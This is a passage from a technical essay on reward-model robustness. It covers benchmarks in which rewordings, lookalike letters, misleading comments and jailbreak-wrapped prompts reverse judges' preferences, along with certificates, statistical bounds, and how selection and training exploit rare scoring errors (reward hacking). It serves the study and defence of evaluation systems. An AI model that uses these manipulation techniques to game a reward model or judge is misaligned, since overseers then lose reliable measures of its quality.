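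The two companies could use the same method. They could write some responses that are honest but rude and others that are dishonest but polite, then measure which quality the score follows and which parts of the network it depends on. The results would describe the role that the internalist cares about, but they couldn't show which company had asked its raters about honesty, because every measurement would be the same for both models.

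### Which practical questions depend on the answer

Running the model is enough to predict the next score, without a theory of content. The same is true of predicting what a policy will learn to write, or checking whether a reworded response keeps its rank. The companies could exchange weight files without affecting any product.

Whether the courteous lie's score of 1.8 is a fault depends on more than the weights. The honesty company should retrain its model on pairs in which a blunt truth beats a polite lie, while the politeness company can leave its model alone. The companies' purposes are enough to settle this, and probably most other engineering decisions too.

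A theory of content matters more when a claim about a model is meant to hold wherever the model is used. Suppose the honesty company sells its weights as an "honesty scorer" to a firm that wants polite chatbots. An internalist would say that the score is still about whatever it was about before, while on a function-based account, the buyer's purpose may change what it is about. The theory also matters to an auditor who receives only the weights. If externalism is right, she can't confirm from the weights alone that the score is about honesty, because she also needs to know what the raters were asked and what the scores are for. If internalism is right, inspecting the weights could be enough in principle, but she would find h + 2q, which doesn't match the label.

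## Whether the judgement survives rewording and a change of context

Whatever a reward model's score is about, it shouldn't depend on anything unrelated to the response's quality. An engineer can test this claim, thesis 2, by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the wording of a correct answer, and scoring the response again.

### Changed scores and reversed preferences

A reward model is invariant under a class of changes if no change in the class alters its judgement. The engineer has to say which class she means, because a model may be invariant under one class and not another. For example, the toy model r = 2a + p gives a response the same score if only its spelling changes, but a different score if only its politeness changes.

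She also has to say whether the judgement is the score or the preference. Suppose someone rewords response B, which scored 1.5 to A's 2.0, to make it more polite without changing its accuracy. If its politeness rises from 0.9 to 1.2 (letting the scale run past 1), B scores 1.8, so its score has changed but the preference for A has not. If its politeness rises to 1.5, B scores 2.1 and the preference reverses.

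Rewording A as well, to raise its politeness from 0.2 to 0.8, would increase its score to 2.6 and restore the original margin of 0.5. For this reason, many tests apply the same change to both responses. A change may make both worse, as needless quotation marks do, but it shouldn't alter which is better.

Preferences matter most when a reward model is used to choose between finished responses. During training, a changed score can do harm even if no tested preference reverses, because the policy can vary its wording and will drift towards whichever version of an answer scores higher.

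### Twenty-eight ways to change the input

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten models that were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven return a score and three are generative judges, and they have between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each RewardBench prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and a model's accuracy is how often it prefers the better one. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell under 28 changes, all meant to leave the better response better:

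- Nine use fixed templates, such as surrounding the text with quotation marks or putting the prompt into a simple cipher.
- Ten imitate noise in real inputs, including paraphrases by a language model, typing errors and mistakes in speech recognition.
- Nine target code, mathematics or requests for harmful help.

The table gives some results for the Skywork model whose layers Nadaf examined. The starting figures vary because not every change applies to every prompt.

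| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93% | 22% |
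| Each piece of code followed by the other | 93% | 15% |

The lookalike letters are the clearest violation of thesis 2. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin "e" to a reader, but the tokenizer turns it into different tokens. This doesn't violate thesis 1, because the network received a different input, but the quality of the answer is the same.

The mathematics result shows a flaw in the benchmark as well as in the models. Every correct answer in that part of RewardBench has its result in a box, and every wrong answer has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scores of correct answers fell and those of wrong answers rose. Some of the model's original 95% accuracy therefore came from recognising the format. Another model, with 20 billion parameters, was unaffected.

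Misleading comments caused the largest drop in the study, cutting a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. Comments don't change what a program does, so the better program still worked. But a comment that calls working code bad is itself a small defect, and this test also treats the two programs differently. When the researchers put "# bad" after every line of both programs, the same model's accuracy fell only to 90%. The larger drop therefore came mostly from what the comments said about the code, not from the clutter they added.

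The change in accuracy understates how many preferences reverse. If 20 preferences in 100 go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 16 points although 24 preferences have changed. One model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true", so at least 12% of its preferences changed. The most accurate of the seven scoring models no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes, so the leaderboard may not reliably show which model will do best on messier text.

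### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their training data were responses with human ratings, so for a response y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ, the loss was

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. The second term's weight, α, is set to 10, so if B scored 1.5 and its courteous paraphrase 2.1, the penalty would be 10 × 0.6² = 3.6. Training could reduce this penalty by giving politeness less weight. Without the first term, the model could avoid the penalty by giving every response the same score.

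| Part of RewardBench | Standard model: original → changed | Paraphrase-trained model: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new model lost less accuracy than the standard model under the changes in all four parts, but it started from a lower level. On safety, it was less accurate than the standard model even on the changed inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the ratings they trained it on didn't specifically cover safety.

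On difficult chat prompts, the loss from paraphrasing barely fell, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. These results don't fit the explanation that the model learned to recognise paraphrases. Perhaps the penalty made it less sensitive to surface detail in general. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with their original ratings also helped, but less.

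To see whether training on paraphrases improved a chatbot's answers, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge which pick was better. They also fine-tuned a chatbot on the picks. The paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of the comparisons, and between 52% and 58% when they compared only answers of nearly equal length. These gains are modest, and the judge was the same model that had written the training paraphrases, so they may only reflect its bias towards its own style.

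### Training on what should matter

A penalty on paraphrases teaches a reward model which differences to ignore, but not which qualities should affect its score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to teach both. They asked a language model which qualities, such as factuality or relevance, determine how good an answer to a given question is. The language model then rewrote answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version. In the toy model, this would mean training on pairs that differ in accuracy.

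For what to ignore, they took two answers, placed them under an unrelated question and labelled the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model should learn not to favour one for its length or style. With a margin m between the two, the tie adds this to the loss:

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The expression is smallest when m = 0. The developers don't have to list the irrelevant features in advance, which is an advantage over methods that target specific features such as length or flattery. But irrelevant answers aren't always equally bad, since one might also be insulting. And a model that ignores length in irrelevant answers may still be influenced by it in relevant ones.

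Every version of the method that used any kind of tie was more robust than a version trained only on better and worse rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties from paraphrases, but warn that a rewrite can accidentally change the content that matters. In the version that did best on changed inputs, they rewrote the worse answer to contain the better answer's content while keeping its own style, then labelled the result a tie with the better answer.

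reWordBench was not yet public, so they rebuilt it with advice from its creators. In one experiment, a standard model scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on the changed inputs, while their model scored 85.2% and 67.9%. The gap narrowed only from about 21 points to 17. Their model gained 7.9 points on the changed inputs but also 4.6 on the originals, so the method seems to have made it better at judging answers generally and somewhat less dependent on wording. By contrast, the paraphrase penalty improved invariance but lowered accuracy on the originals.

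### Searching for a wording that reverses the preference

Average accuracy measures how well a reward model handles changes chosen without reference to that model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Suppose people prefer one response to another, and the reward model ranks them the same way. The model's preference is unstable if some change reverses its ranking while preserving the substance of both responses and the way people would rank them. One such change is enough, even if many others don't reverse the preference.

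To find these changes, the researchers used the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each token influences the score. GPT-4o then rewrote each response at its five most influential positions without changing the meaning. The researchers repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the preference reversed. In a second test, they appended a warning to the better response (for example, that it "may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs of phrases and stopped at the first that reversed the preference.

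The study's main tables include only pairs on which the search had succeeded, so they don't show how often preferences reverse. The appendix gives the success rates for preferences that were correct at the start:

| Reward model | Paraphrase, harmlessness | Added phrases, harmlessness | Paraphrase, truthfulness | Added phrases, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, built on Llama (8B) | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
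| Skywork V2, built on Qwen (4B) | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver (7B) | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

These rates come from a determined search with access to the weights, so ordinary rewording will reverse fewer preferences. On reWordBench's paraphrases, which give a rough comparison, the older Skywork model's accuracy fell from 91% to 75%, so at least one in six of its correct preferences must have reversed without any search. The rate for ordinary rewording is the relevant one for someone comparing two finished chatbots, but the search rate is more relevant to training, where the policy effectively searches for high-scoring wordings by trial and error.

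The truthfulness figures are less reliable than the harmlessness ones. Before any change, the three models preferred the supposedly truthful answer in only 14% to 28% of pairs, far below chance. The researchers counted a generated answer as false if it scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, so some "false" answers may have been true but worded differently.

Some rewrites may also have changed something that matters to the judgement. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better, and the better response suggests breathing exercises. The paraphrase of that response opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". It gives the same advice, but its breezier tone might reasonably count against it in a reply about drinking.

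### Detecting and undoing the reversals

The researchers next looked for signs of these reversals in the activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on each reward model, averaged each feature over the tokens of a response, and took the absolute difference between the two responses' averages. They used a small classifier on these differences to tell the altered pairs from the originals. On harmlessness pairs for the Llama-based Skywork model, it detected paraphrases with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9%, about chance, using the raw activations. For appended phrases, the figures were 93.9% and 68.9%.

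The autoencoder computes the features from the activations, yet the features reveal more, probably in part because of the averaging. If an activation is +1 on one token and −1 on the next, its average is zero, the same as if it had been zero on both. A feature that responds only to positive values averages 0.5 over the same two tokens, so it preserves the difference.

It is less clear what the classifier detects. GPT-4o wrote the altered responses but not the originals, so a classifier that only detected GPT-4o's prose would also score well. When the researchers tested it on paraphrases by another language model, Claude, accuracy fell to 72.5%. It would help to test whether the classifier can distinguish GPT-4o paraphrases that reversed the preference from those that did not.

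They tried two corrections, neither of which retrains the reward model. One suppresses the 200 features whose activity rose most in altered responses. The other trains a small linear head on the features to add a correction to each score, which should restore the right order on altered pairs and stay near zero on ordinary ones. The table shows the share of reversed harmlessness preferences that each method restored:

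| Reward model | Suppression, paraphrases | Suppression, added phrases | Learned correction, paraphrases | Learned correction, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, built on Llama | 29.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 81.3% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen | 44.0% | 60.5% | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Beaver | 25.5% | 39.3% | 65.3% | 100% |

The learned correction works well against appended phrases, but most paraphrase reversals in the two Skywork models persisted under both methods. The evidence that particular features cause the paraphrase reversals is also weak. In a fourth reward model, trained on deliberately corrupted data, suppressing the selected features undid 35.4% of the reversals, compared with 34.8% for 200 features chosen at random.

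Both corrections also damaged some correct preferences. For the Llama-based model, the learned correction for paraphrases restored 20.5% of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed, but it also reversed 6.2% of the correct preferences on unaltered pairs. Ignoring pairs the model initially got wrong, the correction does more good than harm only when paraphrasing has reversed more than about 23% of the preferences. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, however, so the damage may not extend to other kinds of prompt.

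### Changing what surrounds the response

A response's context includes the question, any earlier conversation, what the user has said about themselves and, for a judge that compares answers, the other answer. Changing the context can alter the judgement even if the response stays the same. When the prompt changes, the fair test is whether the higher-scoring of two responses still scores higher.

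Several of the changes in Wu and colleagues' benchmark alter only the prompt. In one, the prompt begins with a quotation of the better response and an instruction to ignore it, followed by the original question. One model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, while that of a judge with 70 billion parameters fell only from 92% to 87%. This change may not be harmless, though, because a response that repeats, word for word, the text the user said to ignore might look like a failure to follow instructions.

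The tests with harmful requests gave clearer results. The researchers wrapped each request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot break its rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses. The request was still harmful, so refusing was still the better response. One jailbreak reduced the share of cases in which the 70-billion-parameter judge preferred the refusal from 91% to 8%. Under the same jailbreak, the older Skywork model went from 91% to 90%. A judge that is among the steadiest when the prompt contains a distraction can therefore be among the least steady when it contains a role to play, so one test of context is a poor guide to another.

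What a user says about the answer can also matter. In Fein and colleagues' experiments, models favoured a wrong answer because the user had proposed it. An engineer could test the effect of naming a user's group in a similar way, by adding "I'm a Catholic" or "I'm a Muslim" to a question about compound interest and checking whether the same response still wins. Changing the language is harder because the responses have to be translated too. The nearest test in reWordBench translated English text into Spanish and back five times, which lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 90% to 75%. But the final text was still in English, so this measures the effect of clumsy rewording, and the translation may have lost some content. To test the effect of language itself, bilingual labellers would need to confirm that the better response was still better in Spanish.

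Answer order affects only judges that see both responses at once. Suppose such a judge would score A 2.0 and B 1.5, but adds 0.6 to whichever response comes first. With A first, A would score 2.6 and B 1.5. With B first, B would score 2.1 and A 2.0, so the judge would pick the first response both times. Running every comparison in both orders exposes this bias, which probably affected Yagubyan's results.

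The amount of material a judge sees can matter as much as its order. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked one model, Jev 1.14, to judge whether a robot was making progress. The model's judgements from two moments of a video matched its judgements from the whole series of sampled frames on only about two thirds of the steps. The whole series contains more information, so some of the disagreement may be justified. But someone who reports the model's judgement without saying how they asked for it omits something that affects the result.

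### Failing to react when something relevant changes

A model that scores everything zero satisfies thesis 2, so an engineer who tested only for invariance could choose a model whose scores don't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Liang and colleagues tested for this opposite error in robotics, where reward models watch video of a robot and judge how well it is doing its task. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots and marked the moments when part of the task was completed or undone. One group of videos contrasts lasting achievements with ones the robot later loses. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over. Of nine models whose scores the researchers plotted for that video, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, while two ended with higher scores than before.

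None of the 27 tested models tracked such setbacks reliably. RoboReward-4B recognised only 4.4% of the steps on which the task moved backwards, partly because it gives just five grades and most changes are too small to shift the grade. Many others reported setbacks that hadn't happened. The typical specialised model did so on a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress.

The results are better for lost achievements than for setbacks in general. Most models detected them more often than their overall tendency to report setbacks would predict, and two detected more than half. But VLAC-Cut detected few of them, even though it had the best combined score for detecting setbacks among specialised models using one camera. Most setbacks in the videos follow a failed attempt or a dropped object, so a model can do well overall without detecting that the robot has undone its own work.

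A common test of these models cannot detect the problem. It checks whether scores rise over time in successful videos, so a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect result. RoboReward-4B's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time on this test, one of the higher results among the specialised models. The model also ranked finished attempts well enough to be useful for selecting training data, but a model that does this well can still be unsafe for rewarding a robot moment by moment.

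The models had particular trouble when a robot put an object in the wrong place, because the movement looks like success unless the viewer checks it against the instruction. General-purpose language models that could process video detected dropped objects much more often than their base rate, but were barely better than that rate at detecting wrong destinations. A text reward model could make the same kind of error by rewarding a fluent, well-organised answer to a slightly different question. These experiments don't show how often that happens, but Srivastava and colleagues' pairs of better and worse rewrites could test for it directly.

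### When the judgement ought to change

If someone asks how much paracetamol to take, the best answer depends on whether they are an adult or a child. A reward model that judged answers the same way in both cases would be wrong. So before counting a changed judgement as a fault, an engineer has to decide whether the change of context justified it.

Moral particularists think that no general rule can settle this kind of question in advance, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Politeness, for example, matters a great deal in a letter of condolence and hardly at all in a proof, and it can be a fault in an emergency warning that has to be short. We could write the toy model as r = 2a + k·p, where k depends on the prompt, but a particularist would doubt that anyone can write down the rule for k.

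Two contexts always differ somehow, so "the context was different" could excuse any change in judgement. The philosopher Joseph Raz accepted a condition that guards against this in his 1999 paper "The Truth in Particularism". Roberts (2023) explains in *The Truth in 'The Truth in Particularism'*, a draft paper defending him, that Raz thought nothing in the domain of value is arbitrary. If one decision is fair and another isn't, some further difference between them must help to explain why. A child's lower body weight explains why the dose should change, but a Cyrillic letter doesn't explain why a correct answer should become worse. A user's religion doesn't explain it either when the question is about compound interest, though it might when the question is what to cook.

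Raz saw no reason to think the explanation must ultimately rest on a difference we can describe without evaluative words. In Roberts's example, someone calls an act cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person and, when asked what made it gratuitous, says there was no justification for it. Each explanation uses another evaluative term, and people normally learn and apply such words this way. Most philosophers reject Raz's conclusion about supervenience. They can reply that the facts about the act still settle whether it was cruel, even if nobody can list them. But Raz's description of ordinary practice doesn't depend on that dispute. A labeller may likewise reject a reworded answer as condescending without being able to list the words that made it so.

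This makes automatic checks of equivalence unreliable. For three of their changes, including the deletion of a single word, Wu and colleagues required the new text to meet a minimum automatic similarity score with the original. A sentence that has lost the word "not" may pass that check. The definition in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is better on this point because it requires that people would still prefer the same response, but the study relied on instructions to GPT-4o to meet that requirement.

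A reversed preference doesn't always show that the model is at fault, because a paraphrase can alter tone, emphasis or precision. A slight change in tone could justify reversing a preference between two nearly equal answers, but not one between a correct answer and a wrong one. Lookalike letters and extra spaces change nothing a reader would care about, so a sceptic would go too far in claiming that a reversal never proves a fault because almost no rewording preserves everything relevant.

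Testing people as well as models on paraphrases would help. One group of labellers could judge the original pairs and another the reworded pairs, with neither group knowing about the other version. Their preferences would sometimes differ, partly because wording matters to people and partly because people disagree anyway. Having a third group judge the original pairs would show how much of the difference was ordinary disagreement. If the model's preferences reversed much more often than rewording alone reversed people's, the excess would be hard to explain as sensitivity to meaning.

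## What can be guaranteed about stability

Wu and colleagues and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* both reversed preferences by rewording responses. Failing to find such wordings would not have shown that none exist. To show that none exist, an engineer needs a certificate, a proof that a judgement stays the same under every change in a stated set of changes to the input or the model. A certificate's value depends largely on which changes the set contains. Where no proof is available, she can use random tests to put an upper bound on how often judgements change.

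### How fast a score can change

A function is Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than Ld, where L is a fixed number called the Lipschitz constant. For the toy model r = 2a + p, L is √5 (about 2.24), the length of the weight vector (2, 1). The score changes at this rate when accuracy and politeness move together in the proportion 2 to 1.

Response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.5. If each response's features can move by a distance of up to d, A's score can fall by at most √5d and B's can rise by at most √5d. A therefore stays preferred as long as 2√5d is less than 0.5, which means d must be less than about 0.11. No larger limit would guarantee this, because if A moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.15) and B moves from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.95), each has moved by about 0.112 and both score 1.75.

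*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for classifiers. If L is known, a single run of the classifier is enough to calculate a distance within which the verdict cannot change, by dividing the margin between the two highest scores by √2 · L. (A reward model's margin is divided by 2L because the model scores two separate texts, and both can change.) Without L, the margin does not show how stable the verdict is. In one example plotted in the paper, an ordinary image classifier had a margin of 10.2 on a picture, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 was guaranteed to keep its verdict on the same picture within a distance of about 0.24.

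L is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid upper limit, but usually one too large to be useful. If each of 64 layers can double a change, the product is about 1.8 × 10^19. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, according to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025), so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Designers who want certificates therefore constrain each layer during training, for example by dividing its weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch any input.

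This works much less well for transformers, which include nearly all current reward models. Attention multiplies its input by weights that it computes from the same input, so its slope, like that of x², can grow without limit, and no single L covers every input. Researchers have replaced attention with Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design used mostly for images. A reward model's token embeddings come from a finite vocabulary, so some finite L should hold for texts of limited length, but it may be far too large to certify anything.

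Even when a theorem is correct, the program that applies it can give false guarantees. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that other researchers found in the code of one certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as stable within a given distance, but an attack within that distance changed the verdict on an even larger share. Some programs also estimate L by a method that approaches the true value from below, which makes the certified distance too large. Numerical drift also reduces the margin. If it can move each toy score by 0.05, the safe distance falls from 0.11 to 0.09.

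### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing avoids having to find L for the network. To smooth a preference, an engineer adds random noise to the embeddings of both responses, records which response scores higher, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. If the winner's probability of winning is p₁ and the loser's is p₂, the majority verdict cannot change within the distance

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

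Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose σ = 0.5 and A wins 90% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the distance is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. This distance limits the combined movement of the two responses, so if they move equally far, each can move by about 0.45.

The formula comes from a worst case. The noise turns the pair of responses into a cloud of points, and A wins in some region that contains 90% of the cloud. As the cloud moves, the vote changes fastest if that region has a flat boundary. The centre of the cloud is then 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary, and moving it that far towards the boundary makes the vote even. For a boundary of any other shape, the centre would have to move at least as far. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is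 itself a kind of Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying network.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original. Suppose the original scores A above B for the exact wording submitted but B above A for almost everything nearby. Most of the noisy votes then go to B, and the developer gets a certificate for a ranking that the original model doesn't give for that wording. A developer who certifies the majority verdict but trains a policy on the original scores has no guarantee about those scores.

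The engineer also has to estimate p₁. If A wins all of 1,000 noisy comparisons, she can be 95% confident that p₁ is at least 0.997, which certifies a distance of about 1.37. If A wins 900 of them, the certified distance is a little under 0.6. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives 2,000 runs of the model per input as typical, which would be too many for most developers who score every response during training.

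### From distances to words

This kind of smoothing adds noise to embeddings because words are discrete and can't be changed by small numerical amounts. A certified distance of 0.64 therefore covers a ball in embedding space, and almost none of the points in it correspond to any text. Replacing one word with a synonym whose embedding is 1.0 away moves the response outside the ball. So does replacing four words with synonyms each 0.4 away, because the combined distance is √4 × 0.4 = 0.8. Adding a word near the start of a response shifts every later token to a new position, which changes most of the coordinates.

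The ball can also include changes that ought to alter the verdict. A network learns embeddings from how people use words, and words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences. If the embeddings of "safe" and "unsafe" are close enough, the certificate covers swapping one word for the other.

The number of dimensions adds to the difficulty. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, two 100-token answers have 819,200 coordinates in total. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves such a pair a distance of about 450. To certify that a preference is stable against changes of up to 0.64, the model has to keep that preference 90% of the time under random changes about 700 times as large.

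Some certificates cover word substitutions directly. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) define these substitutions the same way for text classifiers. Each word's substitutes are its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space, and the certificate covers every sentence made by replacing any number of words with their substitutes. A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has 9^20 versions, or about 1.2 × 10^19, too many to test one by one.

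But neighbouring words are not necessarily synonyms, so the problem with "safe" and "unsafe" remains. The set also excludes paraphrases that reorder a sentence or split it in two. *CluCERT* (2025) measures its certified distance in changed words and estimates it from 1,000 altered copies of each input. It discards copies below a threshold of semantic similarity, but such filters can miss a change of meaning.

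Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothing certificate for text on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they used to sort news articles into four topics. The certificate covered 89.3% of articles against one inserted token, 61.8% against three and 14.6% against five. Sorting by topic is an easy case because most of an article's words indicate the same topic. A preference between two answers may rightly depend on a single word, so we should expect lower coverage for reward models.

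### Certified and wrong

A wrong preference can be more stable than a correct one. The reversed reward model r = −a gives A −0.9 and B −0.3, so it scores the less accurate B higher by 0.6. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, this margin certifies the preference up to a distance of 0.3, nearly three times the distance for the correct preference in the toy model.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people misread certificates. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different verdict. It doesn't show that the verdict is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input, because an input altered to produce a wrong verdict can also have a certificate. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. In their view, only an input's failure to get a certificate provides reliable information.

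This understates what a certificate can do. Suppose someone alters a response by less than 0.64 and the engineer certifies the altered version at 0.64. The original lies inside the certified ball, so the alteration did not change the verdict. Zargarbashi and colleagues use certificates in this way. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within a known limit, but a policy in training has no such limit. If it learns to end poor answers with a phrase that the reward model overrates, certifying those answers would only confirm that their high rank is stable.

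### Random tests and average guarantees

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 response pairs at random, rewords each one and finds no reversals. If the true rate of reversals is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^1000. That probability falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.3%. If n tests find no reversals, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

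The calculation needs no access to the weights and works for a network of any size. It assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive, and that she would have recognised any reversal she saw. It puts an upper bound on how often failures happen but doesn't show which inputs cause them. The 2090 rival would pass easily if few of the sampled texts mentioned that year.

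The result also applies only to the kinds of rewording she sampled. *Reward Auditor* (2025) proposes statistical inference about reward models under realistic changes, such as emphasising the user's main instruction with quotation marks, replacing key words with synonyms or translating the text. One of these changes both translates the text and expands it into a detailed, structured version. A reversal after that change may be justified, because the longer version may be better or worse than the original.

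Zargarbashi and colleagues combine certificates with statistics to reduce the computation needed. They run the computationally intensive smoothing certificate on a calibration set of a few hundred inputs and note which ones it fails to certify. They then use a faster rule that approves an input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold, which they choose so that the rule rarely approves inputs the certificate would fail to certify. They set the threshold more strictly than the calibration data alone would require, so that such approvals remain rare even after an attacker changes an input by up to the chosen distance.

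On a set of photographs, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 runs each. The faster rule approved 56.1%, using one run for the approval and 50 more to obtain the label. The limit on inputs approved despite a changed verdict was 5%, and the measured rate was 2.3%. If the system falls back on full smoothing whenever the faster rule refuses, it approves 72.4% of images with about 829 runs each. That is slightly more than full smoothing certifies because some of the approvals are mistakes.

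The 5% is an average over future inputs and possible calibration sets, so the rate may be higher for a particular class of input. The method also requires the original inputs, before any tampering, to be exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. If the source changes, as it does when a policy changes throughout training, the developer has to calibrate again. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. They didn't test it on reward models.

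### How selection defeats a low failure rate

A failure rate of 0.3% may be harmless if people see responses at random, but systems usually use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring responses. Suppose 0.3% of a policy's responses are bad ones that the reward model scores above all the good ones. If the system generates 1,000 responses and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a bad response whenever the 1,000 include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%.

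This is the same calculation that gave the engineer her confidence limit. A failure rate just low enough to go undetected in 1,000 tests is high enough to spoil the best of 1,000 samples nearly every time. The probability of a spoiled result is 4.7% with 16 samples and 17% with 64. For it to stay below 1% with 1,000 samples, the failure rate would have to be under about one in 100,000, and she would need roughly 300,000 tests without a failure to establish that.

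Training a policy can select for high-scoring responses even more strongly, as it did with the 2090 rival. At β = 10, if one response in a million is bad but scores two points above the rest, training raises the share of bad responses to 99.8%. Random testing before training would almost certainly have missed them.

A short proof shows that a policy can perform as badly as possible even when its reward model's average error in testing is arbitrarily small. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and responses of quality 0 make up a share q of the test distribution. A reward model gives these responses a score of 2 and every other response its true quality. Its average error in testing is 2q, which is tiny if q is tiny. But a policy trained only to maximise the score will write only responses of quality 0, so its regret, the difference in true quality between the best possible policy and the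 trained one, is as large as it can be. Only an error limit below 2q would exclude this reward model, and individual long texts are so improbable that no realistic test could reach a limit that low for all of them.

The proof shows that regret can be high even when error is low, not that training usually produces this result. It also assumes that nothing restrains the policy. If no response can become more than K times as common as it was in testing, a failure rate of q can rise to at most Kq. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as common, so with 16 samples a rate of 0.3% rises to at most 4.8%. For a fully trained policy, K is at most e^(βs), where s is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. If s is 2, then K is 7.4 at β = 1, and failures stay below 2.3%. At β = 10, K is about 485 million and the guarantee is worthless. A strong penalty on drifting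 from the tested policy therefore strengthens the guarantee more than a larger test set does.

### Certifying the direction of an update

A training algorithm could also rely less on scores that a slightly different reward model would contradict. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues proposed a certificate for this purpose in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2026). It covers changes to the scoring weights but not changes to the text.

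Ono and colleagues' method applies to a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, so a response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. They assume that reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, often happens because the reward model gets this sign wrong.

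With a linear head, the advantage is w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the group's hidden states. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The sign is therefore safe for any change in the weights smaller than

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

In the toy model, a group containing only A and B has a mean score of 1.75, so A's advantage is 0.25. A's hidden state differs from the group average by (0.3, −0.35), a vector of length 0.46, so Δ is about 0.25/0.46, or 0.54. The flawed head (2, 2), which prefers the polite but mostly wrong B, is at a distance of 1 from (2, 1), so it is outside the certified range.

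The training algorithm then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. If ε is 0.2 and the reward model has the correct head (2, 1), the factor for A's advantage is 0.63. With the flawed head (2, 2), Δ is only 0.22 and the factor is 0.08, so the mistaken update almost disappears. But a head of (2, 3), which gives politeness even more weight, has a Δ of 0.98 and a factor of 0.80, so most of the mistaken update remains. The method therefore reduces mistaken updates much more when Δ is small than when it is large.

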